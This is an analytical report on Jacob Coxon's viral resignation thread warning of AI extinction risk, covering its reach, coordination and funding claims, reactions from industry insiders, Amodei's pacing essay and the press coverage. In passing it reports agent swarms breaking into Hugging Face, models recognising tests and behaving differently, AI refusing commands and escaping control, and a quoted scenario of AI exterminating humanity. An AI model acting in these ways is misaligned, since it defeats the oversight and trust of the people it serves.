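Most people who see a post on X do nothing, whatever they think of it, and repeated views by one person lower the percentage who appear to react. The 0.47 per cent figure therefore does not show that more than 99 per cent of viewers disagreed with Coxon or didn't care. A like does not always mean agreement either. There were about 40 likes for every reply, which suggests that people who reacted were not mainly there to argue, since hostile reactions on X tend to appear in the replies. The ratio does not reveal the views of the great majority, who did not react.

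The comparison with earlier resignations is more reliable because both figures are view counts. Coxon's opening post had 169 million views, about 28 times the 6.1 million that Lichtenberg reported for Leike's. Sharma's figure covers the first 48 hours, so the fairest comparison is with Forlini's count for Coxon's post at about 44 hours, which was roughly 150 times as high. However, a recommendation system can turn a modest difference in how people respond to two posts into a very large difference in views, so a post with 28 times the views may be far less than 28 times as persuasive or alarming.

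### Explanations of the thread's reach

Almost none of the views can have come from Coxon's followers. MindStudio reports that his account had few followers before the thread and gained more than 100,000 within hours. Even if each new follower had seen the post ten times, that would make about a million views, well under 1 per cent of the total. The rest must have come from other people's reposts and quotations, links elsewhere, and X's recommendations.

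MindStudio thought this pattern did not match the way posts normally go viral, but an obscure account can reach a huge audience on X in a night. X shows many of its users a feed that mixes posts from accounts they follow with posts from strangers that its software predicts they will respond to. Likes, replies and reposts make the software more likely to show a post to others, some of whom respond in turn. A small following is therefore not evidence of manipulation, although it means the first few people to share the thread mattered more than they would have if a celebrity had posted it.

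Chance may matter a good deal in such a process. Lichtenberg points out that one post can spread widely when a nearly identical earlier one did not, for reasons "as mundane as algorithm timing or which accounts amplified it first". If so, it may be pointless to look for some quality in Coxon's thread that was 28 times stronger than in Leike's. Still, the recommendation system keeps spreading a post only if people keep reacting to it, and early luck doesn't guarantee that they will.

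The blogger paddo offers a more definite explanation: "the thread went viral because the building confirmed it". Paddo argues that earlier resignations had met with silence from inside the companies, whereas Hubinger and other current employees publicly agreed with Coxon, which turned one man's claim into a disclosure. Forlini also thought that the quick response from Anthropic's head of alignment had underscored the gravity of the message. According to Forlini, Hubinger also reposted the thread with his comment, which put Coxon's words in front of his own followers.

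The timing is compatible with this explanation but can't establish it. Hubinger replied early enough to have contributed to most of the views. But policy advocates had probably started spreading the thread before then, and people could react to the opening post without seeing any Anthropic employee's response. Hourly view counts for Hubinger's repost would be a better test. If they rose before Coxon's did, that would favour paddo's account. If they rose only afterwards, the employees were more likely adding to the reach of a thread that had already spread widely.

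Dario Amodei's support came too late to add much to the thread's reach. He told CNN on 13 September that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, but paddo reported that the post already had 169 million views that morning, and it was gaining very few more.

The Journal's article appeared alongside the thread, and Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun* reported that Coxon was giving interviews by the next day. Someone created a Wikipedia article about him that Wednesday. Forlini describes the message reaching a group chat of reporters who cover other subjects, one of whom, an arts journalist, asked what to do about "the impending AI apocalypse". The singer Sheryl Crow urged her Instagram followers to take Coxon seriously. People who heard of the thread in these ways could have raised its view count by looking it up on X. But nearly two-thirds of the views came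 in the first 20 hours, and growth was already slowing by the time of the television interviews later in the week.

Forlini also suggests that the public was readier to listen after the Hugging Face incident and amid worries about data centres and jobs, and she points to Coxon's confident tone. These factors help explain why readers kept sharing the thread and why it reached people who don't follow AI. They don't explain why the public listened to Coxon in particular, since more than a thousand AI employees had signed a letter that same summer, when the public had the same worries.

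Coxon's directness might partly explain why the thread spread, since neither the July letter nor Sharma's farewell was as blunt. Yet the technology journalist Taylor Lorenz, whom Forlini quotes, accused him of "vagueposting", the word Gizmodo had used to mock Sharma. Lorenz meant that Coxon had produced no documents or specific incidents. Readers don't need documents to understand that someone who helped build the technology is frightened of it, and a post with little technical detail is easier for strangers to share.

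I would be guessing if I ranked these causes without X's internal records, which should show how many views came from recommendations, reposts and outside links.

 X has every reason to keep such records, and they would settle more than any argument from the outside.

### Claims of coordination and funding

Coxon prepared the thread's launch. Geudens, citing The Washington Post, writes that Coxon acknowledged speaking to The Wall Street Journal before he posted the thread and asking a group chat of about ten people to amplify it afterward. The group included the founder of Encode, which helps explain why Encode's general counsel shared the thread six minutes after it went up.

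Accounts differ on when the Journal published its article. Sceptics cited by paddo put it 18 minutes before the thread, which would be about 23:46 UTC. MindStudio says the two appeared within minutes of each other, and Hopkins says the newspaper followed "within hours". The order matters little, because the article quoted Coxon, so in every account he must have talked to the newspaper in advance. MindStudio is surely right that such close timing "doesn't happen by accident".

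In reply, paddo says this was an ordinary press embargo, in which a journalist gets a story early and agrees to hold it until a set time. People who leave a company with something to say often do this. It lets the reporter check the story and lets the source publish in their own words at the same moment. As Geudens complained, an embargo undercuts the picture of a lone engineer speaking out on impulse, but a carefully planned announcement can still be sincere.

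Planning also explains little of the thread's reach. Companies and campaigners often release stories under embargo and ask their friends to share them, but hardly any of those stories get 169 million views. The group chat may have given the thread the early reactions it needed to enter strangers' feeds. After that, its spread depended on reposts by tens of thousands of people with no known connection to Coxon.

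The charge about money starts with the people who first shared the thread. According to MindStudio, the AI Futures Project names the Survival and Flourishing Fund as its main funder. The fund has directed grants from Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, to the AI Futures Project, Encode and an affiliate of Wildeford's organisation. MindStudio puts the total at several million dollars since 2024. Coefficient Giving, whose programme officer quoted the post, is the philanthropic organisation of Dustin Moskovitz, another Anthropic investor.

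These grants show that the early sharers belonged to a small community with a few large donors, but not that anyone paid for the thread or for sharing it. People who work full-time on the dangers of AI would probably share a warning like Coxon's quickly, and MindStudio concedes that a close-knit community reacting to news would look much the same. MindStudio also found no direct evidence that Anthropic had organised the post.

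The financial motive is odd because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and its investors would not obviously gain from a viral accusation that it was gambling with people's lives. MindStudio suggests that the donors' networks might gain influence over a new federal regulator. That is possible, but the grants are not evidence that they want it.

Goertzel looked instead at Coxon's own past. In 2021, Coxon was a fellow at Newspeak House, a London "college of political technology" that has reportedly taken money from two funds linked to effective altruism. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and some of its largest donors pay for work on AI safety. According to the Capital Research Center's reading of foundation filings, Coxon received a $20,159 scholarship in 2022 from Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and his wife, Cari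 Tuna. Goertzel calls the exact figure "online gossip" because the records naming individual recipients no longer seem to be public.

From this Goertzel concluded that a "long-time AGI doomer" had entered the industry and then picked his moment to speak. He pointed out that 80,000 Hours, a careers service within the movement, has long advised people to join leading AI companies and change them from within. Coxon's history suggests that he knew the arguments about AI risk before he joined OpenAI, but he had said so himself to the Journal. The idea that he joined to stage a resignation is hard to reconcile with DePue's memory of him as a normal researcher who had never been the loudest critic. It would also mean that he first spent three years making the models more capable. Goertzel himself thought Coxon's fears seemed "heartfelt".

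Other versions of the charge rely on evidence less closely related to the thread. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in April that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, had funded 30 projects to make AI-safety content since starting a media programme the year before. According to the programme's application form, the institute planned to spend $100,000 a month. This is good evidence that advocates pay to spread their message online, and it makes it more understandable that people would suspect a sudden viral warning. But the article came out five months before Coxon resigned and is not evidence of who paid for what in September.

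Wang (2026) made the broadest accusation at the end of October, in an investigation for The Stanford Review titled *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*. Wang alleged a "premeditated effort" to win public support for a government-imposed slowdown, using the Hugging Face incident, the July letter and Coxon's resignation. Wang found that Encode and another nonprofit, Guidelight AI Standards, had given the letter organisational support, and traced Guidelight's leaders to effective altruism through their past jobs, donations and forum accounts. Encode was therefore involved in both the letter and the early sharing of the thread.

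The claim that this was "premeditated" is harder to support. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face on their own, and no advocate could have planned that. Groups that had wanted a slowdown for years were ready to act when events helped them, as campaigners generally try to be. To show more than readiness, Wang would need evidence that somebody planned the resignation with Coxon before he decided to resign, and old forum accounts and shared donors are not evidence of that.

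## What people inside the AI companies said

Two of Coxon's former colleagues at Anthropic publicly backed him on the night he resigned, and dozens more people in the industry joined them over the next week. Since his most alarming claim was about what AI developers believe, their replies are the most direct evidence of whether it was true. Some of them had given similar warnings before September, while others said they had only recently become so worried.

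### Anthropic's researchers

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote on X that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He personally put the chance at more than 10 per cent within the next decade. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and that the company was not clearly on track to have one. Axios printed the whole post the next day. The Next Web thought the number was newsworthy, whether or not it was correct, because someone paid to work on the problem had given it in his own name.

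Hubinger's ten-year period runs to 2036, while Coxon had written about the end of the decade, roughly four years away. Someone could accept Hubinger's figure and still think extinction by 2030 very unlikely. In one summary, paddo changed Hubinger's period to "this decade", which makes the two men seem to agree more closely than they did.

Samuel Marks posted his own thread in a personal capacity. He leads a team that Nolan calls Cognitive Oversight and Axios calls scalable oversight. Scalable oversight is the study of how people can supervise AI systems that outperform them. Marks wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction or something similarly bad, possibly within a few years. He said that nobody yet knew how to align these systems reliably and that existing methods could only "nudge AIs towards better behavior". He also pointed to the summer's break-ins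 by models from several developers. In his view, companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors.

Marks also wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", which would support Coxon's claim that executives sound calmer in the press than they feel. But this was Marks's impression, and it may describe Anthropic better than its rivals, since people worried about AI safety founded the company.

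Joe Benton, another safety researcher at Anthropic, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", according to Lichtenberg. Drake Thomas, who also works on safety there, was much more emotional. Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026), which reproduces parts of a CNN report of 16 September, quotes him as writing "I would burn my equity to the ground in a heartbeat" for a 1 per cent higher chance of surviving. He promised readers that he and his colleagues were simply scared and that this was not an over-clever marketing scheme. Unlike Coxon, who had forfeited shares, Thomas had only said that he would give his up. The news site Zeteo asked whether he and his colleagues would really do so once Anthropic's share sale had brought in billions.

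Thomas posted about 21 hours after Coxon, based on the post's ID number. By then Coxon's opening post had more than 100 million views, and Thomas could see that Hubinger and Marks had already spoken. Posting was presumably easier for Thomas than it had been for Hubinger.

Zeteo listed several other employees who spoke up within 72 hours: Anna Wang at Anthropic, Jason Wolfe and Marcus Williams at OpenAI, and Andreas Kirsch at Google DeepMind. Kirsch wondered whether his post would "get me into (more) trouble", which suggests that at least one employee saw a risk in speaking up. CNN counted dozens of supporters across the industry, some of whom made even more dire predictions than Coxon.

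CNN also spoke to anonymous sources. A researcher who had recently left one of the companies said that "a majority would say there's some chance of it killing everyone". That is weaker than it sounds, because the majority could include people who put the chance at one in a thousand. As a reason for speaking now, the researcher said that staff will have less bargaining power once AI can do their work. An employee who reasons this way might speak up in September whether or not anyone else had.

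Coxon told the BBC on 13 September that some of his colleagues were quietly making fallback plans and thinking of buying rural property in case society became unstable, according to The News International's *AI staff are 'genuinely frightened,' ex-Anthropic researcher says* (2026). People who spend money on a refuge probably mean what they say about the danger, but this is Coxon's account of unnamed people, and some of them were only considering a purchase.

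### OpenAI's staff, and the companies' official responses

The clearest warnings from OpenAI came before Coxon's thread. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a blog post, "An Alien Mind", on 6 September. He wrote that an all-out race "seems absurd once one internalizes the seriousness of the stakes", as quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). He did not think any company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. According to Nolan, he favoured voluntary steps to slow down and binding rules for every company. But he also argued that more powerful AI is needed to make later AI safer, which is a reason to keep building it.

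Two days later Coxon wrote that many people at OpenAI had "not deeply internalized" the stakes, using the same verb as Pachocki. The charge hardly fits Pachocki, though it may fit many of the people who work for him. Pachocki's blog post came before Coxon's thread, so it can't have been a reply to it, although paddo lists him among the insiders whose replies turned Coxon's resignation into a disclosure.

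Aidan Clark, a vice president of research at OpenAI, also spoke before Coxon. The ID number of his post dates it to about 17:28 UTC on 8 September, about six and a half hours before the thread. "For the first time, I am asking myself if things are moving too fast," he wrote. He was unsure, but wanted the industry to be able to say what a successful pace would look like.

Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, described a more specific danger in a personal essay. He imagined "self-sovereign" agents that earn money, buy their own computing power and spread across networks beyond human control. He thought this loss of control was "entirely possible" unless people acted. Ball's claim was more modest than Coxon's, since such agents could do great harm without killing everyone.

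OpenAI announced that Paul Christiano, the former head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, was joining the board of its nonprofit foundation. The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* reports that he saw a meaningful risk, in the very near term, of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in which most people could die.

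The companies themselves said little about the thread. According to paddo, OpenAI declined to comment to three outlets, while Anthropic told CBS that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry". Anthropic's claim could be true even if Hubinger was right that the company had no plan for superintelligence, because every other company might have weaker safeguards and no plan either. On the day Coxon resigned, OpenAI told reporters that on 28 August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than GPT-6 Astra, its best public model.

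### Amodei's essay

Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, gave the company's fullest answer. On 12 September he argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly. The next day he told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him."

Coxon and Amodei largely agreed about what was wrong. Coxon had accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence. Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was increasingly able to build the next generation of AI. He said recursive self-improvement was starting to happen across the industry, including at Anthropic, and that companies should pursue it "very carefully, if at all". Both men also feared the effects of competition, and Amodei thought commercial incentives could produce a race to the bottom.

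They drew a similar lesson from the Hugging Face incident, which Coxon had called a warning shot. Amodei argued that a swarm of agents with the same faults but greater abilities could have caused catastrophic damage. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He wanted every leading company to act as if the incident had happened to it.

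This forecast is frightening, but it is about damage to computers and the economy, which Amodei expected to grow if AI became more powerful without safeguards. Coxon had written about everyone dying. Amodei may have been using the softened language Coxon complained about, or he may have chosen the danger he found easiest to defend.

The remedies were further apart. Coxon thought that preventing a global race might take a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities. Amodei wrote that "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

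1. Each leading company gives a team of outside evaluators, such as METR, ongoing access like an employee's. They check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would be legally difficult and would need government support.
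3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as that is possible and they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, whatever its competitors did. Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed to the idea of embedded evaluators, according to CNN.

Coxon had also objected to a private company making such a momentous decision on its own. In paddo's reading, Amodei ignored this objection and left Anthropic to set its own pace while outsiders watched. That is only partly fair, because Amodei asked governments to require evaluators at other companies and to support the later steps, and he wrote that society must have a say. But until governments act, Anthropic does set its own pace.

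### Whether pacing concedes anything

paddo said Amodei's agreement "cost nothing and changed nothing", because Amodei accepted Coxon's account of the danger and then carried on building. This slightly overstates the point. Outside evaluators with an employee's access could discover things that Anthropic would rather keep quiet, and no agreement to slow down can work unless someone can check it. But evaluators don't limit how fast a company develops AI, so a company could complete the first step and still train its next model on the original schedule.

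In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei about the race to the bottom but did not want the industry to regulate itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race, with two consecutive profitable quarters and a share sale on the way. A slowdown that kept every company in its present position would suit the leader, but the leader also has the most to lose if it slows down and its competitors do not.

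Alex Bores, a New York Assemblymember, doubted the companies' sincerity for a different reason. He wrote that technology companies had long said one thing while paying lobbyists to do the opposite, and cited OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat mandatory third-party audits in several states. A company can, without contradicting itself, welcome evaluators it has invited and oppose a law that would force it to admit them. Amodei's call for governments to impose the requirement matters because, without a law, a company could still ask the evaluators to leave.

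Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, was angrier. He accused Hubinger and Marks of announcing that their company was building a weapon of mass destruction and had no interest in stopping. Neither had said that the company had no interest in stopping, though both still worked there. Newport, a computer scientist, doubts that agents built on language models can become superintelligent by themselves. He wanted companies to stop developing agents that run for days without supervision and have powerful hacking tools, and thought this would cost them essentially none of their projected revenue. The cost might be higher. OpenAI announced that week that it had built an "automated research intern", and much of the value of such a system comes from its ability to work for long periods without supervision.

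Amodei gave three main reasons for continuing to build. The first was that if careful companies stopped, either people would lose the benefits, including cures for most major diseases, or authoritarian governments would get the technology. Coxon had described and rejected much the same reasoning in his thread.

His second reason was that safety researchers need capable models to study. He thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because studying alignment in that year's models was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He called current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". He believed researchers could greatly reduce the danger if slowing down gave them even one or two extra years before models became critically capable, and if they used the time well. This is a good argument for studying today's models, but a company could do that without training a stronger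 one.

Amodei (2026) gave the third reason in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He rejected the picture of AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He wrote that the risk depended on how people built the technology, so it mattered who was building it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complained that Amodei asserted, with hardly any argument, that AI would turn out well if everyone did their jobs.

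The third reason also depends on how Anthropic's presence affects other developers. Replacing a careless developer with a careful one reduces the danger, but the careful one may increase it by making the others hurry. Coxon came to think that Anthropic had done this. On 15 September he wrote that Anthropic had "largely initiated" the race to self-improving AI, and that OpenAI had dropped projects such as its video generator Sora because Anthropic "was going for the jugular". He had worked at both companies, so his account carries more weight than an outsider's guess, but OpenAI had ambitions of its own and might have made the same choices anyway.

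The deepest disagreement may have been about China. According to Slashdot, Coxon and Anthropic's leaders disagreed over whether the United States and China could ever negotiate an alternative to the AI race. Coxon told the BBC that a slowdown would work only if it included China. In June, Amodei had told Good Morning America that "we should be willing to at least try" a pause, provided that every relevant player joined, including geopolitical adversaries, and that others could verify it. The argument that Anthropic must keep building because others will is much weaker if such a deal is achievable. Otherwise, a ban on improving American models might let China take the lead.

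### A "Personal Statement on AI Risk"

In mid-September an OpenAI researcher argued in *Personal Statement on AI Risk* that pacing would not be enough even if the companies did it properly. The researcher had worked on AI for more than fifteen years, almost five of them at OpenAI, and had helped develop the Lean theorem prover at Microsoft Research. The researcher welcomed the proposals for outside oversight and coordination, but thought the public discussion had missed a crucial problem: models can increasingly detect when people are testing them.

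The researcher argued that models and swarms of models develop unintended goals during training and often do extreme things to achieve them, and that being able to overpower humanity would give them many new ways to do so. The researcher concluded that nobody should be confident of how a powerful model will behave once it realises that humans can no longer constrain it, and thought a good guess at the outcome was runaway industrialisation that made the planet uninhabitable for people.

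Tests might not reveal this in advance. A model that recognises a test can behave well during it and differently elsewhere, so better results might show only that models had become better at passing tests. The researcher feared that reassuring evidence might not be trustworthy for any model more capable than the current ones. Many AI researchers expect better models to help solve alignment, but this researcher suspected that models might soon bias the advice they give about it.

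The researcher drew the evidence for the first premise from the summer's agent swarms. The researcher accepted that basic precautions could have prevented the attacks, but argued that nobody would have predicted this behaviour, even knowing every mistake OpenAI had made. Some agents had sacrificed themselves for the group, which suggested to the researcher that training had produced odd tendencies beyond a desire for reward. One such incident can support the claim that training has unexpected results, but it is much weaker evidence that those results would include a drive to overpower humanity.

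This argument is a bigger problem for Amodei's case for pacing than his critics' complaints are. He wanted extra time so that researchers could learn from the models, and that time is less useful if stronger models yield no trustworthy evidence. The conflict is smaller for models that already exist, since both people involved could agree that those are worth studying. Amodei wrote in November of looking inside a model to see what it is doing. A method that did this reliably might avoid the problem, because it would not depend on the model behaving naturally during a test.

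### Executives who disagreed

Two chief executives elsewhere in the industry were dismissive. One of them, Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, said that asking Coxon about extinction was like asking an air-conditioning technician about climate change. Hugging Face had been the victim of the July attack, and Delangue later offered to help with the solutions Amodei had proposed. His comparison is a poor answer to Coxon's main claim, because a technician may know little about the climate but can still accurately report what other technicians say in private.

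Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which makes the chips used to train most of these models, reportedly dismissed the warnings outright at a Goldman Sachs conference. The News International notes that he had earlier called claims that AI would end humanity "complete nonsense". People also circulated a quotation in which he called the thread "outlandish", but paddo could not find its original source. Huang had spoken openly that month about the arrival of artificial general intelligence, so he seems to have agreed with the companies that the technology was powerful but not that it was dangerous.

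Employees who disagreed with Coxon had less reason to post than those who agreed, so a long list of supportive replies can't show what share of staff supported him.

### How much of this was new

Many machine learning researchers had acknowledged a risk of extinction years earlier. Nolan cites a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts in which the typical respondent gave a 5 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe. The figure rose to 10 per cent when the question mentioned humans losing control of advanced AI. In February, Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) reported that experts at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies were going public with grave concerns. In August, *We Should Slow Down* (2026) was "categorically in favor" of the July employee letter, which its writer had missed because of a holiday.

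The people who spoke in September had very different records:

| Speaker | Position | Earlier public warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Chief executive, Anthropic | Signed the 2023 extinction statement; supported trying a verifiable pause in June 2026 |
| Sam Altman | Chief executive, OpenAI | Signed the 2023 extinction statement |
| Jakub Pachocki | Chief scientist, OpenAI | Signed the July letter; published "An Alien Mind" two days before the thread |
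| Evan Hubinger | Alignment science lead, Anthropic | Wrote about the dangers of misaligned AI from 2019 onwards |
| Paul Christiano | Joining the board of OpenAI's foundation | Published his own estimates of the danger in 2023 |
| Aidan Clark | Vice president of research, OpenAI | None reported before 8 September |
| Samuel Marks, Joe Benton, Drake Thomas, Anna Wang | Staff, Anthropic | None reported |
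| Jason Wolfe, Marcus Williams | Staff, OpenAI | None reported |
| Andreas Kirsch | Research scientist, Google DeepMind | None reported |

The missing entries are weak evidence that these people stayed silent. Some may have signed the July letter or written about the danger on specialist forums that reporters rarely read. The letter's list of signatories is public, so anyone can check whether they signed, though the list grew over time.

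Hubinger's post was less new than its reception suggested. In November 2025 he had published an essay arguing that alignment remained a hard, unsolved problem. The September post was unusual because he stated the danger in two plain sentences, with a number, while millions of people were paying attention. Axios similarly wrote that the public had only just discovered a debate the researchers had been having for years.

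Several speakers said they had changed their minds. Clark was asking himself "for the first time" whether things were moving too fast, Amodei had become convinced over the previous few months that companies must slow down, and the person who wrote the personal statement no longer thought that the limitations of current models made them much safer. They were reporting new worries rather than admitting to old ones. Hubinger, Marks and Thomas wrote as if they had held their beliefs for some time, but Hubinger had never hidden his. The people most likely to have kept quiet and then spoken because others did are therefore the less prominent employees, whose earlier views the public knows least about.

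## News coverage and the objections to it

Coxon spoke to The Wall Street Journal before he posted the thread, and to magazines, American television programmes and the BBC over the next five days. He added details missing from the thread, including a probability of extinction, a rough idea of how AI could kill people and a first step for the companies to take. Some outlets reported this carefully, while others reported a possibility as a prediction with a date. Critics outside the companies attacked the claim itself, and some thought that talk of extinction mainly helped to sell AI.

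### The interviews

The Journal published its interview with Coxon on 8 September, and the Greek newspaper To Vima also carried it. Coxon told the reporter, Amrith Ramkumar, that "by the end of next year things could be out of control already". He had found Anthropic's safety efforts earnest, but had concluded that no company could responsibly develop AI that outperforms people at a range of tasks unless governments intervened or the whole industry slowed down. He also thought it "kind of insane" that this work was happening "on the MacBooks of some engineers living in San Francisco" and not in a desert bunker like those of the Manhattan Project.

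The Associated Press reported the resignation on 9 September, relying on Coxon's posts because he did not answer its messages. The Minnesota broadcaster MPR News republished the report as *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026).

PBS News Hour invited Ramkumar to explain the story that day in *AI researcher says companies are ignoring catastrophic risks* (2026). He said the warning had drawn attention partly because Coxon was quitting the industry and "no longer has skin in the game". That was slightly wrong, since Coxon still held OpenAI shares. More helpfully, Ramkumar explained that Coxon "wasn't knocking Anthropic" but thought that competition and the race with China prevented any private company from developing AI safely.

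Coxon appeared on CNN with Anderson Cooper on 9 September, in an interview that the celebrity-news site TMZ described in *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Explains Why He Exposed A.I. Fears* (2026). He said that today's AI did not threaten civilisation, but that the speed of its improvement frightened him. He had at first planned only to quit, then decided that the resignation might do some good if it spread on social media. According to the title of a video beside the article, he said he didn't intend the warning to go viral, which is hard to reconcile with his asking a group chat to amplify it. He may have meant only that he had not expected such a large audience.

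Cooper asked whether the companies' calls for policy were "lip service", and Coxon replied that they were "begging to be regulated". His answer was generous to OpenAI, given its efforts to weaken or defeat mandatory audits in several states.

He gave two more interviews that day. He told Axios that models' awareness of being tested, once science fiction, was now "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". He told Booth that OpenAI had "many more people" than Anthropic who were there just for the money or hadn't really thought about the stakes.

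WIRED had published its own interview by 10 September, and Coxon was kinder to Anthropic there than in the thread. *Anthropic Researcher Quits* (Gonzales, 2026) quotes him calling Anthropic "far and away the most responsible player" compared with OpenAI. In the thread he had written that neither company was acting responsibly. The two statements are compatible, since the better of two companies can still fall short, but the thread gave no sign that he rated them so differently. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, rated the two companies closer together. Its summer index of safety practices gave Anthropic a C+ and OpenAI a C overall, and both companies a D+ for existential safety. The index covered evidence only up to 3 June, before the Hugging Face incident.

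By the end of the week Coxon was speaking to much broader audiences. In CBS News' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill us"* (2026), he said that the development of AI "doesn't look that different from say, 'Terminator'", the film series in which machines try to exterminate humanity. On Friday 11 September he appeared on TMZ Live, where TMZ asked him about Scott Galloway, a business professor and podcaster who had called the alarm catastrophising and "techno-narcissism". Coxon thought the criticism was fair to raise but stood by his warning. Two days later he told the BBC about his colleagues' fallback plans.

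Outlets in other countries mostly repeated what American reporters had found. The Bhutanese reprinted Booth's interview, as To Vima had done with the Journal's. The Indian magazine Open asked in *'AI could kill us all'* what would make someone who trained AI systems think the race was moving too fast. The Indian daily Free Press Journal published its profile, *Meet Jacob Coxon* (2026), more than a week after the thread, so interest had lasted at least that long. In Turkey, Harici (2026) wrote that Coxon had stepped down to draw attention to safety weaknesses in the industry, but he told CNN that he decided to quit before he decided to speak out.

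### How Coxon thinks extinction could happen

Coxon has described only in outline how AI could cause human extinction. He told the Journal that once AI systems begin to improve themselves, they could advance far enough to refuse commands. He has also named two ways such systems might kill people: "hacking critical infrastructure" and "extinction-level bioweapons". Both phrases come from *The contagion of fear* (2026), in which Cantrill complained that Coxon did not elaborate on either.

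Ramkumar gave PBS viewers a slightly fuller version, which he presented as the worst case that people in Coxon's camp describe. In this scenario, models train themselves, learn to reject human commands, and gain control of drone swarms or robots. They might then decide that they don't need humans to fulfil their objectives. Ramkumar stressed that these people attach probabilities to each scenario and don't necessarily think this one is likely.

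This outline leaves out why an AI that doesn't need people would kill them, and how it would deal with anyone who survived an attack that killed billions. The forecast "AI 2027", which Coxon told Booth had inspired him, supplies both in one of its endings. Pinker (2026) quotes the passage in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*. A superintelligent AI covers the land with factories and solar panels until the remaining humans get in its way. In mid-2030 it releases a dozen slow-acting biological weapons in major cities, triggers them with a chemical spray and sends drones after the survivors. Coxon's admiration for the forecast doesn't mean he accepts that ending, but the ending is the most specific account linked to him.

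He also gave several different timescales, partly because he was talking about different events:

| Statement | Event | Timing or chance | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon's thread, on what AI developers believe | AI kills everyone | Could happen by the end of the decade | PBS News Hour |
| Coxon to the Journal | Things are "out of control" | Could happen by the end of 2027 | To Vima |
| Coxon to TIME | AI escapes human control | The default course in the next couple of years | Booth |
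| Coxon on CNN | The human species is gone | Might happen within five years | Marcus |
| Coxon on TMZ Live | Human extinction | 10 per cent within ten years | TMZ |
| Evan Hubinger on X | AI kills all humans | More than 10 per cent within ten years | Nolan |

The statements are consistent if Coxon expects people to lose control of AI quite soon and thinks extinction might follow, but probably won't. His figure of 10 per cent is much less dramatic than the thread suggests. If the risk were spread evenly over the ten years, the chance of extinction before the end of 2030 would be a little over 4 per cent. He presumably doesn't think it is spread evenly, but even if all of it came before then, he would still give humanity a 90 per cent chance of surviving the decade. A 10 per cent chance of everyone dying is still an extraordinary risk to accept.

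TMZ also reported that the estimate applied if companies failed to get things under control. The 10 per cent figure could therefore be the risk with no further action, in which case Coxon's overall estimate would be lower.

### What he wants done

Coxon told WIRED that the limits he wanted on recursive self-improvement could start with an agreement between Anthropic and OpenAI, and that international agreements might follow. On PBS, Ramkumar said that Coxon and those who agree with him want the United States, China and other leading economies to coordinate a slowdown if AI becomes too powerful. Ramkumar thought this unlikely at present.

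Anthropic told WIRED that it had consistently acknowledged the dangers of AI, and it has argued for legally enforceable ways for competing developers to coordinate the development and release of powerful models. Coxon and Anthropic agree that companies should coordinate, but they disagree over whether Anthropic should keep building more capable models in the meantime.

Gonzales reports that Coxon remains enthusiastic about what AI could do for biology and medicine. According to Gizmodo, Coxon told WIRED that he might produce "independent commentary" similar to "AI 2027" or work for an auditing or transparency body.

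### Headlines and errors

Many outlets emphasised doom. The Information called Coxon a "doomsayer" in *What Anthropic Doomsayer Jacob Coxon Saw*, and Gizmodo called him an "AI Doomlord". Coxon told Booth that he found the word "doomer" "kind of insane", given what the companies' chief executives had said in public. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms 'gambling with our lives'* (2026) instead emphasised his concern that the companies were pressing ahead with models that could become too powerful to control. That is closer to most of what he wrote, since only one of the seven posts contains the claim about everyone dying. City AM, a British business paper, quoted Hubinger in its headline, *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could 'kill all humans'*, and correctly attributed the words to a colleague.

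Other outlets confused Coxon with Hubinger. Around 14 hours after the thread appeared, the technology site HotHardware published Leong (2026), *Anthropic Safety Researcher Quits, Warns AI Could Kill All Humans By 2036*. Coxon was not a safety researcher, and his thread does not mention 2036, which appears to be Hubinger's ten years added to 2026. On 9 September, the PBS host Geoff Bennett likewise attributed the estimate of roughly 10 per cent to Coxon, two days before Coxon gave that figure to TMZ.

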